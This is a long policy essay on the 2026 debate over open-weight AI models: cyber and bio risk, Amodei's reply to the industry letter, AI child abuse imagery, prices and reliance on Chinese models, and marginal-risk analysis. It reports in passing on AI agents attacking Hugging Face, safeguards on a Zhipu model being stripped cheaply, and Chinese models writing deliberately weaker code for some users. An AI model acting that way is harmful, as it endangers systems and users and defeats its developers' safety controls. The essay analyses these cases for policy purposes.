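These fractions illustrate the logic and don't estimate the real danger. Tests of what models can do are a far better guide to the next open model than the history of GPT-2. In simulated network attacks, open models failed in 2025 but occasionally succeeded in July 2026.

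### Lambert's exception for cyberattacks

Despite his title, Lambert takes the Mythos warning more seriously than earlier alarms. In the same Interconnects essay, he writes that biological risk from GPT-4 was fairly hypothetical, whereas the weakness of existing computer systems is obvious. He accepts that cyberattacks might be "a red line", which would make it morally grey to publish models above some level of ability.

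He gave two main reasons for not yet restricting open models. Outsiders knew little about what Mythos could do or how quickly defenders could use it to repair important software, and he thought few attackers could afford to run such a model. He roughly guessed that it might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, costing around $10,000 a day. He concluded that an open copy would strengthen the best attackers but would not hand "a nuke to every teenager".

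The cost argument is weaker than it looks. At Lambert's price, a week would cost $70,000, which would stop a teenager but not a foreign government or a gang that expects a large ransom. Renting time on a hosted model costs much less. AISI put one long attack run with GLM-5.2 at about $46. GLM-5.2 is weaker than Mythos, but a later model may not be. Lambert also calls it a blessing that open models arrive 6 to 18 months after closed ones. On cyber tasks, the estimates from July and October 2026 put the lag at four to seven months, which is near or below the bottom of his range.

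Still, he rightly wants researchers to measure the cyber skills of open and closed models separately from general ability, and to check independently how much Mythos helps defenders. If open models keep up and the defences prove weak, he would consider regulating specific abilities. He objects to using one specific danger as a reason to restrict all open models, but this is a disagreement about policy, and it would be unfair to say he dismisses concerns about harm.

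The charge of dismissing harm fits a commentary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, much better. Its author writes that the greater risk at the moment "is not a security risk" but the harm to innovation and liberty if the government restricts open models. The author accepts that people may have valid worries about cybersecurity, but gives no evidence for ranking the risks this way and never mentions biology. The author also blames Claude for the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out.

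Some of the people who warn most loudly about AI also leave out open models. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, complains that Dario Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" runs to nearly 20,000 words without mentioning them. Most of the defences in that essay, such as filters and blocked accounts, depend on the developer still controlling the model. The post makes the same complaint about "AI 2027", a widely read forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. Kokotajlo had answered that by the time a small laboratory published a dangerous model, perhaps in 2028, governments would have far more powerful AI to find and stop terrorists, though he was not confident of this. The post objects that his answer depends on worldwide surveillance that does not exist and that few people would want. But it also calls open-source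 software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and does not support regulating open AI today, so people who worry about open models don't always want to restrict them.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

The clearest exchange between the two camps was in July 2026, when the US government was considering action against Chinese models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The list had grown to 235 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), and Microsoft closed it at more than 270. On 27 July Anthropic, which had not signed, published a reply by Amodei.

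| Question | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Do open weights help the economy? | Yes, through wider access, more competition and more control for customers | Yes, though they help competition "at least for some use cases" |
| Can a developer control a model after publishing it? | No, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse | No, and it is very difficult to add guardrails or monitor use |
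| Should the government ban open weights? | No | No, and a ban on Chinese models would not stop bad actors |
| What should happen about distillation? | Use targeted laws against unlawful copying and leave ordinary distillation alone | Use targeted laws, and crack down on copying on an industrial scale |
| Should the law require safety tests? | They favour rigorous testing but don't say whether it should be compulsory | Yes, before release, for every sufficiently capable model |
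| Should the US sell advanced chips to China? | They don't discuss it | No |
| Do open weights help defenders? | Yes, because defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | Not necessarily more than they help attackers |
| Do open weights make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes, because more people can examine and improve the models | The opposite is at least as likely |

The two sides agree more than their public quarrel suggested, and each partly argues against positions the other doesn't hold. The signatories spend much of their letter opposing a prohibition that Amodei doesn't want either, although some officials were considering one. Amodei rejects the idea that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier and that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories made weaker claims, writing that defenders need comparable models and that openness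 "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

Two factual disagreements remain. One is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a powerful open model, and the answer seems to differ between cybersecurity and biology. The signatories use only cybersecurity as an example. Their best evidence is the break-in at Hugging Face, where the open model GLM-5.2 reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions after closed American tools had refused, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Amodei doesn't explain what a defender should do when a closed model refuses to help. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* notes that he only links to a news report about the incident. He argues instead from biology, where he fears that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even in the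 best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use.

The signatories never mention biology. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they describe a loss of control over copies and say nothing about what the worst copies could do. They also ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That would be a sensible standard for most products, but applied strictly to pandemics, it would rule out protection until after the first one, unless a test result counts as a demonstration, which the letter leaves unclear. This omission is the best support for the charge that defenders of open models dismiss extreme harm.

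The other disagreement is about safeguards, and each side describes a different stage of the work. People who have the weights can find flaws and test repairs that a company might miss, as much of the research on tamper-resistant models shows. But only a closed developer can give a good repair to every user at once. So open weights may help researchers invent safeguards while making them harder to deploy. Amodei partly accepts this, because he calls new work on modular training promising for open models. He also writes that testing should decide whether open models pose an increased risk. The signatories praise rigorous evaluation too, so the real dispute may be over who runs the tests and what happens to a model that fails.

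### Do supporters of restrictions ignore the cost?

Most supporters of restrictions acknowledge the harm to open research. Anderljung and colleagues called open release an important public good and warned that licences could concentrate power. Amodei also calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, from mandatory tests, which suggests he takes the harm into account.

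Amodei acknowledges that research and competition could suffer, but he doesn't estimate how much they would lose if a strong model failed its test. The exemption doesn't help scientists who need a strong model to study its dangers. He also doesn't say how dangerous a model would have to be to fail. That standard matters most to developers of open models, who may have to withhold a model that fails.

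Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, draws the harsher conclusion that advocating what amounts to a ban is advocating a ban. This would be right if the standard were so strict that no strong open model could pass. A looser standard would stop only the models that testers found dangerous, which is quite different from banning a category. Amodei hasn't said where he would set the standard, so his critics can reasonably suspect a ban, but they haven't shown that his proposal amounts to one.

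Anthropic recognized the downsides of restrictions when they applied to its own models. After the government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the company called the order disproportionate and argued that other models, including GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. It warned that the precedent could halt new releases by every leading developer. About 100 cybersecurity leaders also signed a letter saying that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. The Next Web notes that this closely resembles the July letter's case for open weights.

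The resemblance is real, but it is possible to hold both positions. In June Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to models it controlled, which is less risky than publishing weights. Its argument about alternatives is also an argument about marginal risk, and it should apply equally to open models. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a new open model adds little risk. But a closed rival with working filters is only a partial substitute, because it will refuse some requests that an open model would answer.

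### What a commercial motive shows

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain enough influence over their regulator to make its rules serve them. Critics of restrictions fear that companies with closed models will exaggerate the danger to win rules that their open competitors can't meet. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic "won't stop until they kneecap open source". The investor Bill Gurley attributed the company's reluctance to sign the letter to its business strategy. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Amodei denies the charge.

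A person's motive is a reason to check their claims and look for what they left out, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. A company that sells burglar alarms has an interest in talking about burglary, but that interest doesn't change the burglary rate. Motives are more useful for judging policies, because one can ask whether a company's proposal burdens its rivals more than the supposed danger requires.

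By that test, Anthropic's record is mixed. A ban on Chinese models would bring it the clearest commercial gain, but Amodei opposes one, at least in public. His concern about publishing models also predates the company. He and Jack Clark, who both later helped found Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement in 2019. This suggests he is sincere, though he could still be wrong.

The measures he does support suit Anthropic well. *Cui Bono*, a commentary on the dispute, notes that chip controls and action against distillation protect closed companies' investment in training. The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. If that is true, Anthropic has lost something directly. Mandatory tests would burden Anthropic too, but probably less than a newcomer, because it already tests its models extensively. This is a good reason for the government to write the tests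 itself or have independent experts do so, and to help small developers pay for them.

The companies that defend open models have as much at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build and run models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Hindustan Times notes that Meta could give away its Llama models without hurting its advertising business, and so undercut rivals that sold theirs. For Microsoft, cheap open models mean more customers for its cloud service, Azure, and less dependence on expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts*. Palantir, which also signed the letter supporting open models, is building custom open-weight models for US government agencies with Nvidia. The letter asks policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups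 and researchers, which would help science but also Nvidia and Microsoft. If capture means using public policy to help one's own business, the companies defending open models pose that risk too.

Business interests don't predict everyone's position. Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they offer mostly closed models. But signing is easy, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that OpenAI is said to still be lobbying against open weights. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Companies' requests on draft laws and in private meetings would reveal more about their aims than a public letter does.

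Discounting everyone with a motive would leave very few sources. Even academics who depend on free models have an interest, although usually a smaller one. It makes more sense to rely on evidence that outsiders can check. AISI and CAISI have no models to sell, and the laboratory trial with beginners found little benefit from AI, though many specialists had expected more. Governments have their own reasons to favour domestic companies, so their tests need checking too, but anyone with enough computing power can repeat a test on an open model.

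### Sexual images and children

While companies argued about future catastrophes, the number of known AI-generated child sexual abuse images rose quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that monitors such material, found 6,310 of these images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the annual total will be nearly three times that of 2025. Most of the images showed girls and children aged seven to 13, and some showed children under two.

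Report Remove, a British service that blocks intimate images from appearing online, had received 420 reports in 2026 from children who believed that someone had faked or manipulated an image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes such images as an increasingly prominent threat.

These figures cover only what analysts found or children reported, so the real totals are almost certainly higher. Some of the rise could come from better detection or greater awareness. Reliable counts of fake sexual images of adults are scarce. The IWF total includes still images from AI tools in general and doesn't separate open models from closed ones. Nobody can calculate from these figures how much of the harm open models cause.

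There is good reason to think that open models cause some of the harm. Someone who runs an image model at home can remove its filters and make pictures without a company seeing the requests. Lambert, who defends open models, concedes in Interconnects that image models are "well past the first red line", because anyone can easily get open ones that produce sexual deepfakes (fake images of real people). This also weakens the same essay's argument from false alarms. If sexual deepfakes count as a warning that came true, the record is one correct warning and three false alarms, and the equal-reliability calculation gives the next warning a 1/3 chance of coming true instead of 1/5.

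Neither the July letter nor Amodei mentions sexual images, although Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, was one of the letter's first signatories. By the letter's own standard of "real and demonstrated harms", victims of these images have one of the strongest claims to protection. Amodei's proposed tests cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend. A dispute over Chinese language models prompted both texts, so the omission doesn't prove indifference. But the complaint of neglect is a fair one about the policies, because neither side's proposals would help these victims much.

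Rules aimed at extreme risk miss fake nudes mainly because of how they define danger. SB 1047 set the bar at mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A fake picture of one girl falls far below that, however badly it hurts her, and thousands of separate cases don't count as a single disaster. A model also doesn't need to be very capable to make a fake nude, so a threshold based on training compute or general ability would probably exempt it. Even a model that passed every check for hacking and virology could still produce abuse images on request.

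Separate laws for separate harms are reasonable, provided that legislators write them. Britain has made it illegal to adapt an AI model to create child sexual abuse material or to distribute such a model, and developing a model designed for this carries up to five years in prison. The offence depends on what a person does with a model, so it covers models of any size and doesn't restrict ordinary research. It does less about general-purpose image models that people misuse in private. Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, wants companies to build tools that nobody can abuse in this way. For open image models, that would require safeguards that users can't remove, which is still an unsolved problem.

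## What would restrictions do to companies, prices and reliance on Chinese models?

Both the companies arguing over open weights and the many firms that use them have money at stake. American businesses now use open-weight models, most of them Chinese, for much of their routine AI work because these models are cheap and easy to adapt. A ban on Chinese models would raise costs for many of these businesses, while a limit on the most dangerous models, regardless of origin, would not affect most of their current work.

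### Why open weights push prices down

Companies usually pay for a language model by the token, the word fragment that a model reads or writes. The developer of a closed model sets the price, and a customer who finds it too high has to change models. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model. Suppose a host spends $1 on computing for every million tokens and charges $3. A rival can download the same weights and charge $2, and another can charge $1.50. The price settles a little above $1, which leaves the hosts little profit. They usually don't have to recover the cost of training, because they got the weights for free.

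The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes the low price of Chinese models to the number of companies that can host them, including Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI. Customers can also switch hosts without changing models, or run the model on their own machines, so no single supplier has much power over them.

Hosts compress a model's weights to different degrees and run them with different software, so the same model can give better answers at one host than at another. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports tests in which more expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not show which host would do a given task well. A small firm without the staff to test hosts may therefore save less than the listed prices suggest.

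Prices have fallen very quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the drop at about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and argues that from May 2024 competition, rather than better technology, drove the cuts. The paper also measures how concentrated the market is, using an index that adds up the squares of the companies' market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

On the concentration index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal-sized companies score 2,000. Over three years the index fell from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly the change from two equal-sized companies to five. Open weights probably contributed to the fall, but new closed competitors would lower the index too. A statistical test can show when the pace of price cuts changed, but it can't prove that competition caused the change.

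Price also matters less to buyers than one might expect. *State of AI* (2026) studied 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. It found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. At that rate, a model thirty times cheaper than another would get only about 17% to 25% more use. The study compares different models, some of which are cheap because they are weak, so this result can't predict how customers would respond if one model's price changed. But it fits the study's broader finding that customers use closed models for the most valuable tasks and open ones for large volumes of cheaper work. A restriction on open models would hurt that cheaper work most.

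### What the House investigation found

In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China began to investigate why American companies use Chinese models, and they published their report on 20 November. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the report's finding that 60% of the tokens American customers requested on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. The committees did not work out what companies pay to run open models on their own machines.

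Chinese models also lead on other measures. They made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American models, according to the Manhattan Institute. Dunivin found that Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use in scientific papers that used a single model family. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest ranking the committees consulted.

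The committees studied three companies closely. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility".

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had put 25 Chinese model families to uses that each cost at least $5,000 in computing. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had ever paid a Chinese developer. The committees chose these three large technology companies because they used Chinese models, so the examples show how such companies use the models but not how common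 that use is.

### What OpenRouter cannot show

The committees warn that data from services like OpenRouter, including the 60% figure, could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter doesn't record use by companies that run the models on their own machines. Airbnb's hundreds of thousands of daily tasks may not appear in that data.

But the figure could also be too high, because OpenRouter's customers may be unusually keen on cheap models. Developers who want to compare prices have a good reason to use a routing service, while a large company with an OpenAI or Anthropic contract doesn't need one. Nobody knows whether the figure is too high or too low overall.

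Tokens also differ from money. If open models handle a share s of all tokens, and closed models cost r times as much per token, then

open models' share of spending = s / (s + (1 − s) × r)

If open models account for 60% of tokens, they would receive 23% of spending if closed models cost 5 times as much per token, 13% at 10 times and about 5% at 30 times. The committees' ratio of 30 is a maximum, so open models' share of spending on OpenRouter is probably higher than 5%. Still, open models can account for most tokens while closed companies collect most of the revenue.

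### What happened when Washington restricted closed models

The US government's June 2026 orders were a partial test of how customers react to restrictions, although the orders limited closed models. One order led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, and OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, and that DeepSeek took a clear lead.

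Most of that fall probably had other causes. The restrictions began in June, so they can't explain what happened in the five months before. By April, models from Chinese laboratories already handled more than 45% of the tokens on OpenRouter each week, up from 1.2% for Chinese open-weight models in late 2024. Closed models were also getting more expensive, and GLM-5.2, a strong free model, came out around the time of the restrictions. To isolate the effect of the restrictions, a researcher would need weekly figures from just before and after the orders, and to compare customers who had used the withdrawn models with similar customers who had not.

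The interviews suggest that the restrictions changed some minds. One founder of a music start-up compared losing Fable to losing a drug, and called the episode a powerful moment for seeing open source as an alternative. Another executive said large companies no longer buy from only one laboratory. Hugging Face could use Fable again by July, yet the three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Either the customers who left in June stayed away, or price and quality mattered more than the restrictions all along.

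The episode suggests that if the government made the legal status of open models uncertain, careful companies would start looking for replacements before any ban took effect. Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor has an unusually good alternative because SpaceX, which bought its parent company in August, makes the Grok models. A smaller firm would have to pay another company for a replacement.

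### Would domestic rules hand open models to China?

Opponents of restrictions often argue that American rules would leave the open-weight market to Chinese developers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that people everywhere will choose the best models regardless of where they come from, so if American rules favour closed models, American developers will publish fewer good open ones and customers who want open weights will take Chinese ones.

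But China took the lead while the United States had no such rules. The Manhattan Institute blames American companies, which publish open models too irregularly for other firms to plan around. The leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Money is another obstacle. Brookings notes that investors have put far less into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States is already behind, and a restriction could make it much harder to catch up.

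The size of the effect depends on the rule. An American limit on publishing dangerous weights would bind Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI, but not Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose models foreign hosts could keep selling. So at the top of the market, Brookings is probably right that a rule in one country would help foreign rivals. American developers could still publish models well below the limit, as they do now.

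Brookings also compares Chinese AI models with Chinese electric cars, arguing that high American tariffs raised prices for American drivers and slowed innovation at home while Chinese cars spread abroad. The comparison supports the case against banning Chinese models, since a ban would also shield American companies from competition. It is less relevant to safety rules for American developers, because those rules don't protect American companies from foreign competition.

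The position of Chinese laboratories is also less secure than the argument assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American progress. If American laboratories held back new models for longer, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy. The article also argues that the revenue American laboratories lost would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. But it is about slowing or delaying the best American models, most of which are closed. Its conclusions are of little use for judging a rule that stopped only open releases, because Chinese laboratories could still learn from closed models.

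By November, tighter controls on chips and distillation seemed to be slowing Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that they could fall nine months behind, and an allegation that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had delayed its releases. If that continues, the best suppliers for American companies that depend on open weights could fall behind even without a ban.

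### Antitrust relief in exchange for open models

The Manhattan Institute wants the companies least willing to publish open models to publish more of them. The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them work together against security threats such as distillation without being penalised under competition law. Under the institute's proposal, any laboratory that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk test.

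The idea would give American companies an alternative to Chinese models without forbidding anything, and the tests would apply to what a model can do. But the released model has to be good enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish and harmless to the laboratory's business, and the Manhattan Institute admits that the range of models that meet all three may be narrow.

Chinese open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so to beat them a laboratory would have to release a model that many customers were still paying for. Releasing a two-year-old model would lose it little revenue, but few people would want that model. A laboratory might reasonably decide that antitrust protection wasn't worth the lost revenue. Cooperation among the largest companies could also weaken competition between them, and it raises the same worry about regulatory capture as licensing does.

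### Is dependence on Chinese models a danger in itself?

Supporters of restrictions reply to Brookings that dependence on China is already a reason to act. The House committees compare Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the national security think tank CNAS, adds that the spread of Chinese models among American firms is displacing American open-source developers. It rejects a ban, but also says it would be wrong to ignore the risks.

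The evidence from the three companies only partly supports the comparison with Huawei. DoorDash said that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately. Unlike replacing Huawei equipment, replacing a model doesn't require removing hardware, and a company keeps the weights it has already downloaded.

Companies could lose access to future models. The committees say that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions that would include open weights. A firm that built its products on Qwen could keep using its old version but would gradually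 fall behind competitors with newer models. This would be expensive, though much less so than tearing out a telephone network.

Security worries are harder to assess. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that when the investigation began, Representative John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen, said Chinese models put Americans' data at risk. That is a good argument against sending private data to a service in China, but a weaker one against Airbnb's use of downloaded weights on American servers, where the developer has no access to the data.

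The model itself could still write insecure code. The Manhattan Institute cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned topics such as Tibet. The consulting firm Booz Allen found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. These results are some evidence of a security risk, so Brookings is too dismissive when it says that people who cite threats to national security offer "little to no supporting evidence". But the tests don't show that anyone planted the flaws, and the Manhattan Institute knows of no public evidence that the Chinese state has put a backdoor in a model.

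Some companies already take precautions. DoorDash treats everything a model produces as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model files. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert, who predicts that companies will "as always" ignore security to save money. DoorDash is a counterexample, though a rich technology company can afford better checks than a small water utility.

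### What Congress and the White House were considering

The most ambitious of the House report's 12 recommendations is a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and federal agencies as early customers. The programme would also give American developers a lawful way to train on the outputs of closed American models. Uren supports the plan but expects lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic to object strongly to this last part, because open developers would in effect be distilling those companies' models.

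Other recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and remove them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. Federal cybersecurity grants could not pay for them, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These measures would extend an order, made public in October, that banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. The committees also want a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models and other parts inside a product.

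In their July letter to DoorDash, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee accepted that companies have practical reasons to use Chinese models, and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses. They don't propose a general ban on private use, and their approach is far milder than Senator Hawley's bill. But a ban on Chinese models in government contract work could affect many private firms, because a company that sells to the government may find it simpler to drop the models everywhere than to keep two versions of its product.

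Congress was also considering a gentler approach. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Companies could still choose Chinese models under such a law, so it would affect prices mainly if it led to better American models.

In November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the aim was to "name and shame" companies without a ban that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan would go further.

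Disclosure would take Airbnb very little effort, and with it Cursor's customers would have known what Composer 2 was built on. It would be more work for a company like DoorDash, with 25 model families, or for one whose suppliers don't know which model is inside their own software. Disclosure is also useful only if customers care which model a product uses. If they do, some firms will pay more for an American model that does the job no better. The government might have to disclose its own use too, since Reuters found an Alibaba model on a federal website in September.

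### Rules based on origin and rules based on danger

All these restrictions on Chinese models depend on where a model came from, whereas a rule aimed at extreme risk would depend on what the model can do. The table compares the likely effects on American companies of a broad ban on Chinese models, such as Hawley's, and a limit on publishing or hosting dangerous models from any country. The verdicts are inferences from the evidence above.

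| American company | Broad ban on Chinese models | Limit on dangerous open models |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of open models | Loses its strongest open rivals, but also Chinese models to build on | Can't publish its most capable models unless it makes them safer |
| Hosting company | Loses some of its most popular products | Loses only the models above the limit |
| Firm with routine tasks, such as Airbnb | Has to replace models that work, probably at a higher price | Little change |
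| Firm that needs strong models, such as Cursor | Has to rebuild on an American model | May need a closed model for the hardest work |
| Chip maker | Could gain or lose, depending on which models replace the Chinese ones | Small loss if fewer companies run their own models |

The effect on chip makers is the hardest to predict, because closed models need chips too. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and if the most popular open models came to run best on those chips, foreign hosts would have a reason to buy them instead of Nvidia's. An American ban on using Chinese models would not prevent that.

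A rule based on origin also has to define what counts as a Chinese model. Brookings points out that Hugging Face investigated its break-in using a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed. Some of the largest American open releases of 2026 also started from Chinese models. If a ban covered these modified versions, it would restrict American developers, but if it exempted them, a company could avoid the ban by slightly fine-tuning a Chinese model and renaming it.

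The committees' most alarming evidence is about what Chinese models can do. They report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that testers cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The report also describes break-ins at several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would not have protected those banks. An American open model with the same capabilities would be just as useful to a criminal, and a rule based on a model's country of origin would allow it.

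A rule based on danger has the opposite gap: it would let a power company run a weak Chinese model that writes insecure code for certain users, because a weak model can't cause a catastrophe by itself. The committees' proposal to keep Chinese models out of sensitive parts of critical infrastructure makes more sense for that risk than a capability limit. The proposal would also cost American business far less than a general ban, since Airbnb, for example, could keep using Qwen to summarise its support calls.

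## How could a regulator compare the risk of an open release with that of a closed one?

A rule based on danger needs a way to measure how much danger a release adds. The best-known method estimates marginal risk by comparing the world with a new open model to the world without it. This method is very useful for exposing gaps in an argument. But the estimate depends on what the regulator compares the model to, and the method doesn't set a limit on acceptable added risk. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 describe what developers should do before a release but mostly leave others to set that limit.

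### One threat in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from computer security, where specialists work out who might attack a system and how. More than half of its 25 authors were academics, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host open models. They applied the method's six steps to the automated search for software flaws. Their verdict dates from February 2024, so the analysis is worth redoing with newer evidence. Suppose a small criminal group wants to break into a hospital's computers and demand a ransom for its records.

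The analysis begins with the threat, including the attackers' resources and method, because a lone hacker and a government would work differently. Here the attackers are five people with rented servers and a few hundred thousand dollars, who hope a model will find a flaw the hospital hasn't fixed.

The next step is to estimate the existing risk, meaning what the group could do without any open model. It could already do quite a lot, since attackers have long used fuzzers, which feed software odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. Attackers also need only one usable flaw, while the hospital has to protect itself against all of them.

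The third step covers existing defences. A well-run hospital has several layers of protection, so that one flaw doesn't give an attacker access to the whole network. Some software makers pay outsiders to report flaws. Bengio and colleagues list other measures, such as asking for a second proof of identity at login, dividing a network into sections, and keeping backups offline so that a victim can restore its files without paying a ransom.

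In the fourth step, the analyst asks how much risk open models add. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for software flaws with an open model, and they rated the marginal risk as low. That rating looks out of date, because Kimi K3 has since completed one attack on a simulated company network and its safeguards did not prevent the attack. A closed model would refuse some of the same requests, although Kapoor and colleagues doubted that a provider could reliably tell a criminal looking for flaws from a security team doing the same. The marginal risk for a poorly protected hospital is probably no longer low, but nobody has measured it with real attackers.

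The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders can respond to the added risk. Defenders can use AI too. Bengio and colleagues note that Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. Kapoor and colleagues thought that such tools favoured defenders, who have better access to their own systems. But a software fix only protects a hospital that installs it promptly.

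The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. Because they stated these assumptions, a regulator in 2026 knows which parts of their conclusion to recheck.

Kapoor and colleagues followed the same steps for fake sexual images and reached the opposite conclusion. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but a fine-tuned open model lets an unskilled user depict a particular person on an ordinary laptop. Closed image models at least have guardrails. The researchers considered the marginal risk from open models considerable and thought it would be hard to defend against.

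### Gaps in the earlier warnings

Kapoor and colleagues also graded seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found that six had not completed every step. They judged that Gopal and colleagues, in their experiment with the 1918 influenza virus, identified a threat but didn't assess the existing risk, the marginal risk, the ease of defence or the uncertainties in their own work. Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks included no account of the existing risk and no evidence of marginal risk.

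These gaps help explain why the argument continued without being resolved. One researcher could show that a model gave accurate information about a dangerous virus while another showed that the same information was on the internet, and both could be right because they were completing different steps.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed. It just can't show by itself that open models increase the risk. Supporters of open models sometimes forget, when they cite the framework, that such a study can't show the risk is small either.

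### Small additions add up

Suppose a regulator approves any release that adds no more than 10% to the risk left by the previous one. Ten models come along, and each adds 5%. All ten pass. If each release adds a share g, then after n releases

total risk = starting risk × (1 + g)ⁿ

With g at 5%, ten releases raise the risk by 63%, and fifteen more than double it. If the regulator instead compared every model with the starting risk, the second release would fail, because two increases of 5% compound to 10.25%.

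*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning without the arithmetic. It recommends that developers periodically review whether the combined effect of past releases has changed the level at which a model becomes too dangerous to publish.

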